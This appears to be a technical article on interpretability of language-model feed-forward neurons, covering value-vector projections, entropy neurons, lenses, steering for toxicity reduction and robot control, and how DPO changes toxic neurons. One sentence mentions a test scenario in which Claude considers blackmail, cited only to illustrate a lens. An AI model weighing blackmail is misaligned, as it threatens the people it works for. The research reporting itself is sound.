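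Their annotators found value vectors with clear concepts in every layer of GPT-2, including the first. This may be because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score possible next tokens. Its early neurons could be writing in the format of the input, where a word's vector describes the current token. Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons in the first two layers respond to a single word or word fragment, and suggest that the model uses them to extend the token's embedding. A list of related words in an early layer may therefore describe the word the model has just processed, and be of little use for working out which word comes next.

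### Effects that pass through later layers

A neuron can change a prediction in two ways. Its direct effect is the change in the final logits when its sub-update reaches the unembedding matrix and the outputs of all later layers stay the same. The vocabulary projection covers only this effect. Its indirect effect comes from later layers that change their outputs in response to the sub-update. Researchers measure the total effect by switching the neuron off and letting the rest of the model run.

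Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that act on attention heads in later layers. A head's attention weights sum to one, and heads often put nearly all of this weight on the marker at the beginning of the text, which contains no information about the content. In the median head of GPT-2 Medium, the vector it takes from this marker is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A head that attends only to the marker therefore adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

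A neuron can switch off a head if its value vector makes the head attend to the marker. To find such neurons, Gurnee and colleagues projected the value vectors onto the attention head instead of the vocabulary:

h = (W_Q v) · k_start

Here v is the value vector scaled to length 1, W_Q is the head's query matrix, and k_start is the attention key of the marker. The head compares a query with the key of each earlier token to set how much weight that token gets. A high h therefore means that the neuron increases the weight on the marker.

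They confirmed the effect by removing a neuron's contribution from the input of one head and leaving everything else in place. For the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 and a head in layer 5, this made the head attend less to the marker and increased the head's output. The neuron's effect on the prediction depends on what the head would otherwise have copied from the text, which differs from sentence to sentence. The top tokens in the neuron's vocabulary projection wouldn't reveal this role.

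Other early neurons respond to a token's position in the text. Gurnee and colleagues found them mainly in the first three layers, using a procedure that Voita and colleagues had applied in 2023 to OPT, a family of models from Meta. A position can't be expressed as a list of words either, so these neurons presumably matter because later layers use the information.

Some evidence suggests that early neurons have large effects overall. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) examines neurons that respond to the same texts in separately trained copies of a model. Switching these neurons off changed the final predictions considerably, and those in the early layers were especially important. Since early layers contribute little directly to the final answer, much of their effect probably passes through later layers, although the experiment didn't measure direct and indirect effects separately.

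*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's paper on the Jacobian lens, measures how strongly a feed-forward layer in Claude Sonnet 4.5 responds to single directions of equal length. The value vectors of neurons from the preceding layer produced outputs about as large as random directions did. Directions that the Jacobian lens associates with particular words produced outputs up to ten times as large. This suggests that the next feed-forward layer responds mainly to what many neurons write together. But the researchers call the measure approximate, because in normal use the layer's response also depends on everything else in the residual stream.

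Indirect effects can also cancel direct ones. A suppression neuron that responds to a strong prediction will fire less if the prediction weakens. If a researcher removes a neuron that promotes years, the neurons that suppress years may become less active and make up for part of the loss. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this might explain self-repair, the tendency of models to compensate for removed parts.

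### Neurons that change only the model's confidence

Some neurons affect the prediction without favouring any token. Gurnee and colleagues found one while looking for neurons with unusually large weights. Training penalises large weights, so they reasoned that a neuron with large weights must be useful. Neuron 945 had the fifteenth-largest weights in GPT-2 Medium, yet its value vector changed the differences between token scores less than any other neuron's did. It is in the last layer, so it can't affect the prediction indirectly through later layers.

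The final layer normalisation divides the residual stream by its spread, σ. If a neuron adds a long vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix almost ignores, σ grows and all the logits shrink towards each other. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the probabilities become more even. Gurnee and colleagues named these neurons entropy neurons because entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability.

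Suppose the logits of "trumpet", "horn" and "thing" are 4, 2 and 0, and a neuron doubles σ, which halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0. The probability of "trumpet" falls from 87 to 67 percent and that of "thing" rises from 2 to 9 percent, although the neuron promotes neither word. To double the length of the residual stream, a vector at right angles to it must be about 1.7 times as long as the stream, which explains why such neurons need large weights.

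Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's coefficient at various values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher coefficients on the entropy neuron sharply increased σ and raised the entropy, but mostly left the rank of the correct token unchanged. They also found a neuron in the previous layer whose value vector points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886). Activating it reduced σ and made the model more confident. In some cases, a higher coefficient on the entropy neuron lowered the entropy, so the mechanism may be more complicated.

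*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to find these neurons from the weights alone. A standard decomposition of the unembedding matrix sorts the directions in the residual stream by how strongly they affect the logits. For the smallest GPT-2, the researchers took the 12 weakest of the 768 directions as the part of the stream that the matrix effectively ignores. Then they computed what fraction of a value vector's length lies in this part:

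ρ = ‖V₀v‖ / ‖v‖

where V₀v is the component of the value vector v in the 12 directions. A random vector would have a ρ of about 0.125, the square root of 12/768. In the last layer, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest effects through layer normalisation. The last layer of Llama 2 7B has a distinct group of neurons with high ρ too, so the mechanism isn't limited to GPT-2.

The best causal evidence comes from a study by Baroni and colleagues, who removed layer normalisation from GPT-2. They switched off the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium one after another. In the original model, entropy fell by over 3 percent, but prediction error changed by only 0.1 percent. In the version without layer normalisation, neither changed, so the neurons have no noticeable effect on these measures except through the normalisation.

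Projecting an entropy neuron onto the vocabulary still gives a list of the top 30 tokens, and the tokens alone don't show that their scores are close together. Computing ρ for a whole layer takes one decomposition and one matrix multiplication, so it is a quick check before labelling a neuron. It is most useful for the final layers, because a direction that the unembedding matrix ignores might still affect any later layer.

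### Other ways of reading the middle layers

Most attempts to read earlier layers insert a correction before the unembedding matrix. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) multiplies the residual stream by a matrix and adds a fixed vector called a bias. Each layer has its own matrix and bias, trained so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The Jacobian lens also uses one matrix per layer, but researchers calculate it from the average effect of small changes at that layer instead of training it.

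The table compares the two with the plain logit lens. The example question, given to Claude Sonnet 4.5, has the answer "red" and requires the model to think of Mars without mentioning it. The percentages show how far through the network each layer is.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None | Training a matrix and a bias for each layer | Computing gradients on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens |
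| Top tokens in the example | Meaningless fragments before 58%, then "Mars" and "red" | "red" from 38% onwards | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Match with the final prediction | Between the other two in most layers | Best | Worst in most layers |

The tuned lens is the best at predicting the model's answer because that is what researchers train it to do. This makes it less useful for finding out how the model reached that answer. Anthropic's researchers tested the three methods on six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts highest on every set, and the tuned lens ranked them lowest.

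They also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the residual stream. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions, although choosing prompts with hidden intermediate steps favours a method designed to reveal those steps.

For value vectors, the tuned lens has a further problem. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its matrix changes almost nothing, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens comes from the bias. The bias is the same for every input. If a neuron adds mv to the residual stream x, and the tuned lens has the matrix A and the bias b, the change in its result is

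(A(x + mv) + b) − (Ax + b) = mAv

so the bias cancels out. Where A is close to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, this is just mv. The tuned lens would then produce nearly the same token list as the ordinary projection in the very layers where a correction is most needed.

The Jacobian lens suits value vectors better. It can replace the usual projection Uv with UJv, where v is the value vector, U is the unembedding matrix and J is the lens matrix for the layer. The result includes the value vector's average indirect effect through later layers. Ten prompts were enough for the lens to outperform the other two lenses, so a rough version doesn't need much data. However, computing J requires a separate backward pass per prompt for every dimension of the residual stream, and a large model has thousands of dimensions. Once J is computed, each value vector takes only two matrix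 multiplications.

The average can hide effects that depend on context. If a neuron switches off an attention head, it may make one word less likely in one sentence and a different word less likely in the next, and these effects would largely cancel out. UJv would also miss entropy neurons, because their value vectors still end up in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. In about the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. Anthropic's researchers don't know whether the lens fails to find content that could be put into words or whether these layers contain none.

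The lens also has only one direction per token. In a scenario where the model considers blackmail, the lens shows "black", the first fragment of the word. A variant called the template lens can show whole words. For each of about 12,700 common words, it averages the model's internal vectors just before the word would appear, across passages that lead up to it. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But it needs a few hundred runs of the model for each word, and it sometimes shows the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

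Developers could also train a model so that every layer is readable from the start, instead of correcting the reading afterwards. Oskin tried this by pushing all the layers of his small models towards the output directions during training. The models did as well as ordinary ones on perplexity and two language benchmarks, but the middle of the network used only about 14 effective dimensions instead of about 25. The effective dimension is the number of equally active directions that would give the same spread of vectors. The drop left the models less room for intermediate results, which did not show up in any of the three tests.

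Even a good lens translates only a small part of the residual stream into tokens. After subtracting what random directions would explain, the directions that the Jacobian lens associates with tokens never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4.5's residual stream. When the model processed a sentence in the past tense, a separate classifier clearly detected the tense, but "past" ranked far down the lens's token list. A model can use a property without representing the word for it, and a neuron that contributes to such a property may have no meaningful token list under any of these methods.

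## Reducing toxic output by turning up non-toxic value vectors

A feed-forward layer can make insults less likely just by raising the scores of other words. In 2022, Geva and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 less toxic. They found ten value vectors with top tokens such as "safe", "thanks" and "calm", and fixed their coefficients at 3 while the model generated text. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent.

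### Choosing the vectors

They searched the top 30 tokens of the value vectors for words such as "safe" and "peace", then picked ten vectors that had coherent token lists and seemed to promote different kinds of harmless words. This took less than five minutes, and they didn't try to improve the selection afterwards. The layer and neuron numbers match GPT-2 Medium, which has 98,304 value vectors, so they picked about 0.01 percent of them. All ten are in layers 14 to 23. The table shows three.

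| Layer | Neuron | Some of the top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1395 | safe, neither, safer, course, safety, apologize |
| 17 | 3209 | peaceful, stable, healthy, calm, trustworthy, impartial |
| 18 | 2921 | thank, thanks, apologies, apologise |

Some of the other lists are less coherent. The one in layer 23 contains "free", "fit", "legal" and "leg", and a person might not have labelled it as related to safety.

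They chose a second set of ten value vectors without reading the lists. For each value vector, they joined the top 30 tokens into one text and scored it with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. Then they drew ten vectors at random from those that scored below 0.1.

### Prompts and toxicity scores

The prompts came from *RealToxicityPrompts*, for which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long on average, as a prompt. They had five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, write 25 continuations per prompt. For 1,225 prompts, every model produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves, while others are harmless but contain an opening quotation mark or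 the start of a phrase like "full of".

Geva and colleagues had GPT-2 continue each of these 1,225 prompts by 20 tokens. Their figures overstate how often GPT-2 is toxic in ordinary use, because the prompts were chosen partly based on GPT-2's own most toxic outputs.

Perspective API scored the continuations from 0 to 1 on several attributes, including toxicity. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Gehman and colleagues, the toxicity score can serve as a probability, so a score of 0.7 means an estimated 70 percent chance that the text is toxic. An obvious but mild insult can therefore score higher than an ambiguous threat. Geva and colleagues counted a continuation as toxic if its toxicity score was above 0.5.

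Detoxify, an open-source classifier that researchers can run on their own computers, similarly outputs scores from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for subtypes such as threats, insults and identity-based attacks. Such classifiers tend to rely on individual rude words, which matters for a method that works by changing word choice.

### Results

Geva and colleagues compared the vectors with two other methods. The first, a word filter, prevents the model from writing any word on a banned list. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) introduced the second, self-debiasing, which has the model predict each token twice, once normally and once with added text that encourages toxic language. If the added text raises a token's probability by d, the method multiplies the token's normal probability by exp(−λd), where λ sets the strength, then rescales all the probabilities to sum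 to one. For example, an insult might have a probability of 10 percent normally and 15 percent with the added text. With λ = 50, the value Geva and colleagues used, the method would multiply the 10 percent by exp(−2.5), or about 0.08, before rescaling.

The table shows the percentage of continuations that scored above 0.5 on each attribute.

| | GPT-2 | Ten hand-picked vectors | Ten automatically chosen vectors | Self-debiasing | Word filter |
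|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 58.5 | 30.8 | 52.7 | 37.2 | 46.9 |
| Severe toxicity | 49.2 | 24.8 | 44.0 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| Sexually explicit | 34.1 | 20.4 | 33.2 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Threat | 16.4 | 6.0 | 13.3 | 7.8 | 16.3 |
| Profanity | 52.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 | 32.0 | 32.3 |
| Identity attack | 16.8 | 8.8 | 15.3 | 8.4 | 14.7 |
| Perplexity | 21.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 | 23.9 | not reported |

The hand-picked vectors gave the lowest rate for every attribute except identity attacks. The word filter barely reduced threats, probably because a threat doesn't have to contain a banned word. The drop from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, measured over more than a thousand prompts, is far too large to be chance.

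The advantage over self-debiasing is less certain, because the hand-picked vectors also raised perplexity more, by 17 percent compared with 10 percent. Schick and colleagues had tried several strengths of self-debiasing, set by λ, on GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2. With a λ of 50, the share of toxic continuations fell by 43 percent and perplexity rose by 10 percent. With a λ of 100, toxic continuations fell by 52 percent and perplexity rose by 22 percent. The ten vectors, which reduced toxicity by 47 percent, fall between these two settings on both measures. The models differ in size, so this is only a rough comparison, but self-debiasing might have matched the vectors if Geva and colleagues had used a higher λ. The vectors do require less computation, since self-debiasing has to run the model at least twice for every token.

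### Why the hand-picked set worked better

The automatically chosen vectors reduced toxicity only from 58.5 to 52.7 percent, although Perspective had rated their tokens as harmless. Most lists of words are harmless. A vector that promotes drinks or units of weight would score below 0.1, but it wouldn't particularly make the model's output more polite. The ten automatic vectors are therefore close to a random sample of the vectors that the classifier rated non-toxic.

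This makes them the closest thing to a control group in the experiment. If any disturbance of the model reduced toxicity, for instance by making the text incoherent, the automatic set should also have produced much of the reduction. The gap between 52.7 and 30.8 percent is good evidence that the content of the lists matters, and that a person can pick useful vectors by reading those lists.

However, the two sets may also differ in other ways. The hand-picked vectors are all in the upper half of the network, where a vocabulary projection describes a neuron's effect more accurately, while a random draw would usually include vectors from early layers. The hand-picked set also raised perplexity by 3.6 points, compared with 2.1 for the automatic set, so it may have changed the model's output more regardless of what its vectors mean. The result also comes from a single draw of ten vectors, so we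 don't know how much another draw would change it.

### Fixing a coefficient as a form of steering

Fixing a neuron's coefficient mᵢ at 3 changes the layer's output to

FFN′(x) = FFN(x) + Σᵢ (3 − mᵢ)vᵢ

where the sum runs over the chosen neurons in that layer. If mᵢ is usually close to zero, the added term is close to 3vᵢ whatever the input is.

This is probably a good approximation for GPT-2 Medium, because most of its neurons have a slightly negative coefficient on average. For these neurons, fixing the coefficient at 3 adds slightly more than three times the value vector. Geva and colleagues did not report the usual coefficients of their ten neurons, so some may be exceptions.

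Adding nearly the same vector to the residual stream at every step is steering. The usual formula, as *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives it, is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the residual stream at some layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering coefficient. Researchers normally compute v from the model's internal vectors on example texts. Geva and colleagues instead took their vectors from the model's weights, so they needed no examples.

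With the coefficient fixed, the neuron's key vector no longer has any influence. The experiment therefore shows that pushing the residual stream in these directions makes the text less toxic, but not that GPT-2 normally uses these neurons to avoid toxic text. The neurons that promote toxic words can still fire, so the added vectors only compete with them.

The choice of 3 is somewhat arbitrary. Geva and colleagues call it relatively high, but the figure they refer to shows token scores, which depend on the value vectors as well as the coefficients. They used the same value for all ten vectors, although value vectors differ in length and in how strongly they promote their top tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a way to even out these differences by giving each concept its own coefficient, so that its largest effect on any output token is always the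 same size. More commonly, according to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), researchers try a range of coefficients and keep the one whose outputs people or a language model rate highest, but that coefficient may still fail on new prompts.

Because the coefficient is fixed, the ten vectors also push all text towards thanks and safety equally strongly, even text that needs no correction, such as a recipe. One alternative in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* measures how far the residual stream already points in the desired direction and changes it only if that measurement is below a threshold.

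### Missing controls

The most useful extra control would have been to turn up random value vectors from the same layers, scaled to raise perplexity by the same amount. Vectors with clear but neutral topics, such as food or months, would also help. If these controls reduced toxicity nearly as much as the non-toxic vectors, the method would mainly be changing the subject rather than making the tone more polite. A model that answers an insulting prompt by repeating "thank you" would also get a low toxicity score, and measuring perplexity on existing text would not reveal the repetition.

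Human ratings could settle this. Schick and colleagues had people judge 100 pairs of continuations and found that self-debiasing with a λ of 100 made the text slightly more fluent and coherent, despite the higher perplexity. Geva and colleagues reported no such ratings for their method. They also didn't vary the coefficient, which would have shown whether toxicity falls steadily as it increases. They didn't reverse its sign either, which should have made the text more toxic if these vectors separate polite from toxic language.

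### Finding and switching vectors with LM-Debugger

*LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) turns this procedure into an interactive tool for GPT-2 models. For any input, the tool lists the top tokens before and after each feed-forward layer and the ten largest sub-updates in that layer. Users can also search the top tokens of all value vectors for keywords and look up groups of similar vectors.

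They can then switch any vector off, which sets its coefficient to zero, or on, which sets it to the coefficient of the largest sub-update in the same layer. The strength therefore adapts to each layer. In one example from the tool, a large sub-update in layer 17 has a coefficient of 9.79, about three times the value used in the toxicity experiment.

The developers demonstrated the tool on the sentence "My wife is working as a", for which GPT-2's top predictions were "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". They searched for "software", "developer" and "engineer" and found two suitable value vectors, one in layer 10 and one in layer 17. With both switched on, the top predictions became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer".

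This is a striking change for two vectors out of 98,304, but it doesn't correct the bias behind the original prediction. The vectors would presumably push any sentence towards software, including one about a husband. This is also a single example, and predicting one word is easier than writing a passage.

In a second demonstration, Geva and colleagues switched on five vectors for positive words or six for negative words while GPT-2 continued restaurant reviews. After "Service in this place is", the positive vectors led to "a good place to make the right efforts to make" and the negative ones to "a waste of a bunch of crap that is too". The sentiment changed as intended, but the positive continuation makes little sense. Geva and colleagues showed only sample texts, without scores for sentiment or fluency.

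### Steering robots with word vectors

Researchers have since applied the method to vision-language-action models, which control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually build these models by further training a model that already handles images and text, and some represent movements as tokens in the vocabulary.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues first checked whether the value vectors still had readable token lists after this training. They sampled ten vectors per layer from the robot model π0 and from PaliGemma, the Google model it is based on, and looked for patterns in each vector's top 30 tokens. Patterns were about equally common in both models, even though π0 outputs only movements.

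Such a model never outputs the word "slow", so raising that word's score cannot itself slow the robot down. Any effect has to come from later layers that respond to the concept, or from the scores that the same value vector gives to movement tokens.

Häon and colleagues tested OpenVLA, a robot model built on Llama 2 7B, on ten simulated tasks such as putting objects into containers. They fixed the coefficients of 10 or 20 value vectors for "fast" or for "slow" at values from 2 to 20. The robot's hand moved 28 percent further on average with the "fast" vectors than with the "slow" ones. This compares two interventions, so it doesn't show whether "fast" made the robot faster than normal. In another test, vectors for "up" from the first half of the network moved the hand by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.086 for vectors from the second half. That fits the evidence that vocabulary projections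 describe late layers better than early ones.

They then used a version of π0 to operate a real robot arm. They had trained it on demonstrations at various heights and speeds, with instructions that mentioned neither. For each concept, they fixed six value vectors at a coefficient of 10 and recorded ten runs. They included two controls that the GPT-2 experiment lacked: six random value vectors, and the unmodified model with a word like "low" added to the instruction.

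| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| "Low" vectors | Lowest movements of all conditions |
| "High" vectors | Similar to no intervention |
| "Slow" vectors | Smallest movements per step |
| "Fast" vectors | Similar to no intervention |
| Random vectors | Little different from no intervention |
| Extra words in the instruction | Weaker effect than the vectors |

The comparison with random vectors makes the results for "low" and "slow" fairly convincing, although Häon and colleagues tried only one random set. They suggest that "high" and "fast" failed because the model already moved high and fast by default. In the speed tests, the arm carried out only the unmodified model's movements, while the researchers recorded what each steered model would have done at the same moment. They therefore didn't show that a steered robot completes the task more slowly.

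Strong steering can also stop a robot from completing its tasks. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenVLA completed its tasks when steered with fixed coefficients. The table gives averages over four sets of simulated tasks.

| Coefficient | Success when steering height | Success when steering speed |
|---|---|---|
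| No steering | 71% | 71% |
| 5 | 71% | 72% |
| 10 | 71% | 58% |
| 20 | 27% | 2% |

A coefficient of 20 did not reliably produce the intended behaviour, since the hand's average height fell in all four sets of tasks and its average speed fell in two. Babu and colleagues therefore adjusted the coefficient continuously, based on how far the robot was from a target height or speed. Their best version, which they trained separately for each task, raised success to 74 percent for height and 76 percent for speed, but it changed the average speed by less than 2 percent in every set of tasks. They consider averages misleading because the hand stands still while grasping. However, their measure of speed during active movement hardly changed either, so the robot seems to have succeeded more often partly because the controller steered it very little.

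Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) turned vectors for one direction up and vectors for another down in DualVLN, a navigation model (*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*). Promoting "left" over "right" increased left turns by 7.8 percent and reduced right turns by 3 percent. Promoting "forward" over "turn" increased forward movements by 3.2 percent and reduced left turns by 19.3 percent, but right turns by only 0.8 percent. All the changes were in the expected direction, but each experiment used five episodes and had no random vectors for comparison.

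A test on another robot was less encouraging. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) told a robot to "Approach the chips" when both red and yellow ones were on the table. They set the coefficients of six value vectors for "red" or "yellow" to 10 and measured which chips the robot came closer to in ten runs. The results overlapped with those of six random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect, whereas Häon and colleagues had found the opposite for height and speed.

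The difference may come from how the model produces movements. Jin and colleagues used π0.5, in which a separate network computes the movements from the language model's internal vectors. When they removed 16 random sparse-autoencoder features from a late layer of the language model, the robot completed about as many simulated tasks as before. Removing 16 from the first layer cut success by 15 to 90 percentage points. So although OpenVLA responded most to steering in late layers, a late-layer value vector may have little influence on π0.5's movements, even if its token list is clear.

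## Toxic value vectors and how much of toxicity they carry

Finding and weakening the value vectors that promote toxic text is a more direct approach than turning up those for polite words, which leaves the neurons that promote insults in place. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports that subtracting a single such vector in GPT-2 Medium cut toxicity by a third. Other researchers have since switched off hundreds of these neurons at once, with much smaller reductions.

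### Finding toxic vectors with a probe

Instead of searching token lists for keywords, Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe, a linear classifier that reads the model's internal vectors. They used the Jigsaw dataset of 561,808 comments, each with a label for toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, they averaged the last layer's residual stream over all tokens to get a single vector x̄. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, who later trained the same kind of probe, the predicted probability is

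P(toxic) = σ(w · x̄ + b)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Training sets the vector w and the constant b so that toxic comments get a high probability. The vector w is then a direction for toxicity in the residual stream.

The probe was right on 94 percent of the comments held back for testing, which is less impressive if most of them were harmless. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained a similar probe on Jigsaw data in which fewer than 10 percent of the comments were toxic. Their probe was also right 94 percent of the time, but calling every comment harmless would have been right more than 90 percent of the time. It gave a random toxic comment a higher score than a random non-toxic one 86 percent of the time, a measure that doesn't depend on how many comments are toxic.

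A value vector has as many dimensions as the probe vector w, so researchers can compare their directions. Lee and colleagues kept the 128 value vectors in GPT-2 Medium with the highest cosine similarity to w. Several of these promote tokens with a clear theme. One vector in layer 19 promotes swear words and words for rubbish, and another in the same layer promotes sexual terms. A vector in layer 12 promotes accusations of arrogance and hypocrisy, and one in layer 16 promotes words for shame and cowardice. The probe was trained on whole comments, not on these token lists, so the agreement is good evidence that the vectors are related to toxicity.

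To find out what the 128 vectors have in common, Lee and colleagues stacked them into a matrix M and applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites a matrix as

M = UΣVᵀ

The rows of Vᵀ are directions at right angles to each other. Σ contains one number per direction, which measures how much of M lies along it, and U specifies how the original vectors combine the directions. The leading direction accounts for as much as possible of the vectors' total squared length, and each later direction accounts for as much as possible of what is left. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a total squared length of 20. Their leading direction, (1, 0), accounts for 18 of that, and (0, 1) accounts for the other 2.

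The leading direction of the toxic vectors promotes general insults and swearing, and the next promotes sexual terms. A third promotes sexual words mainly about women, a focus that Lee and colleagues attribute to the dataset and the model. Together, such directions span a toxic subspace.

### Subtracting a vector

Lee and colleagues then steered GPT-2 away from one toxic vector v at a time by subtracting αv from the residual stream at the last layer, where α sets the strength. They had the steered model continue 1,199 of the hardest prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and measured the toxicity of its continuations with Perspective API. They also had it continue 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and compared the results with the real continuations using F1, which combines the share of generated tokens that appear in the real text with the share of real tokens that the model generated. The last row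 of the table shows a model that they retrained to be less toxic. They chose α so that each subtraction raised perplexity about as much as this retraining did.

| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| Subtract a toxic value vector from layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.3 | 0.192 |
| Subtract the leading SVD direction | 0.268 | 23.5 | 0.193 |
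| Subtract the probe | 0.245 | 23.6 | 0.193 |
| Preference training | 0.208 | 23.3 | 0.195 |

After the value vector was removed, GPT-2 completed "You are such a piece of" with "work" instead of a swear word, and "Holy" with "Cow".

These results show that the vector separates toxic words from other words, but not that its neuron makes GPT-2 toxic. The subtraction happens at the last layer, so no later layer can respond to it. Apart from the final normalisation, it lowers each token's logit by α times the token's static score, by the same amount at every position. It therefore works like a graded word filter that takes its word list from the value vector, whether or not the neuron was active. Like the experiment with polite words, this one had no random vector for comparison.

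### Preference training

The retrained model in the table is the result of direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method needs pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one not. It minimises the loss

L = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

averaged over all pairs. P is the probability of the preferred continuation under the model in training, divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. N is the same ratio for the other continuation. The number β controls how strongly training holds the model close to the original.

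When training starts, the two models are identical, so P and N are both 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the model then becomes twice as likely to write the preferred text and half as likely to write the toxic text, the loss falls to 0.626 with β = 0.1. The loss depends only on these ratios, so the model can lower it without changing much else.

Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation in each pair was GPT-2's own, and they used the probe to steer the other towards toxicity. The two texts therefore differed partly along the probe's direction, so we should expect the training to move the model away from that direction.

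Toxicity fell by more than half, but the weights barely changed. Every set of parameters, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity of over 0.99 with its original. The coefficients of the toxic vectors did fall, which Lee and colleagues traced to a fairly constant shift in the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' key vectors.

The shift came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the direction opposite to the shift, but they still contributed to it because most GPT-2 neurons have slightly negative coefficients. If a value vector changes by −δ and its coefficient is −0.05, the layer's output changes by +0.05δ. The training did not remove GPT-2's toxic capability, and Lee and colleagues showed that the change was reversible.

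### How much of the training's effect the toxic neurons explain

Lee and colleagues' account suggests that DPO works mainly by reducing the activity of a few toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2025 and found it incomplete. Andrew Lee's *Publications* page lists both studies, so this is partly a correction by one of the original researchers.

One experiment used activation patching, which replaces a model's internal values with values from another run or another model. In the model before DPO, it replaced the coefficients of the 256 neurons closest to the probe with their average values after DPO, and left everything else unchanged. If DPO worked through these neurons, patching them should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did. Patching reproduced 23.9 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5 percent in Mistral 7B, 3.1 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5 percent in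 Gemma 2 2B.

The gap between models may partly reflect their sizes, since 256 neurons are about 0.26 percent of those in GPT-2 Medium but 0.06 percent of those in Llama. Yang and colleagues also tried patching only the neurons with at least one toxic token among their top ten. GPT-2 had 59 of them, which reproduced 19.7 percent of the effect, almost as much as the 256. The other models had between 3 and 14, which reproduced at most 2 percent. Selecting neurons by their top tokens therefore finds useful ones in GPT-2, but few in the newer models.

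### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron adds along the probe's direction. This contribution is the neuron's coefficient multiplied by the dot product of its value vector and the unit-length probe. After DPO, the contribution fell for 52 to 58 percent of neurons and rose for the others, so the overall reduction is a small difference between two large, opposing totals.

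They sorted the neurons with reduced contributions into four groups by the direction of the value vector and the sign of the average coefficient before training. The last four columns show each group's share of these neurons.

| Value vector points | Coefficient before | Effect of DPO | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Neuron adds less toxicity | 7% | 25% | 29% | 30% |
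| Towards toxicity | Negative | Neuron removes more toxicity | 39% | 24% | 21% | 20% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Neuron removes more toxicity | 3% | 25% | 21% | 20% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Neuron adds less toxicity | 51% | 26% | 29% | 30% |

Lee and colleagues had considered only the neurons in the top row. Neurons in the bottom row look harmless, but they add toxicity because their coefficients are negative.

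The sizes of the groups are weak evidence about toxicity. Almost any vector has a slightly positive or negative dot product with the probe, so even neurons unrelated to toxicity, such as those for kitchenware or verb endings, belong to a group. If half of the coefficients are negative, as in the three newer models, we would expect groups of roughly equal size by chance. GPT-2's groups are uneven because most of its neurons have a negative average coefficient.

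The patching results are more informative, but Yang and colleagues measured toxicity in those experiments with Detoxify, so the scores aren't comparable with those of Lee and colleagues.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity, after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity, 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
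| Toxicity, all four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| F1, original model | 0.193 | 0.225 | 0.231 | 0.221 |
| F1, after DPO | 0.195 | 0.221 | 0.228 | 0.223 |
| F1, all four groups patched | 0.170 | 0.207 | 0.213 | 0.209 |

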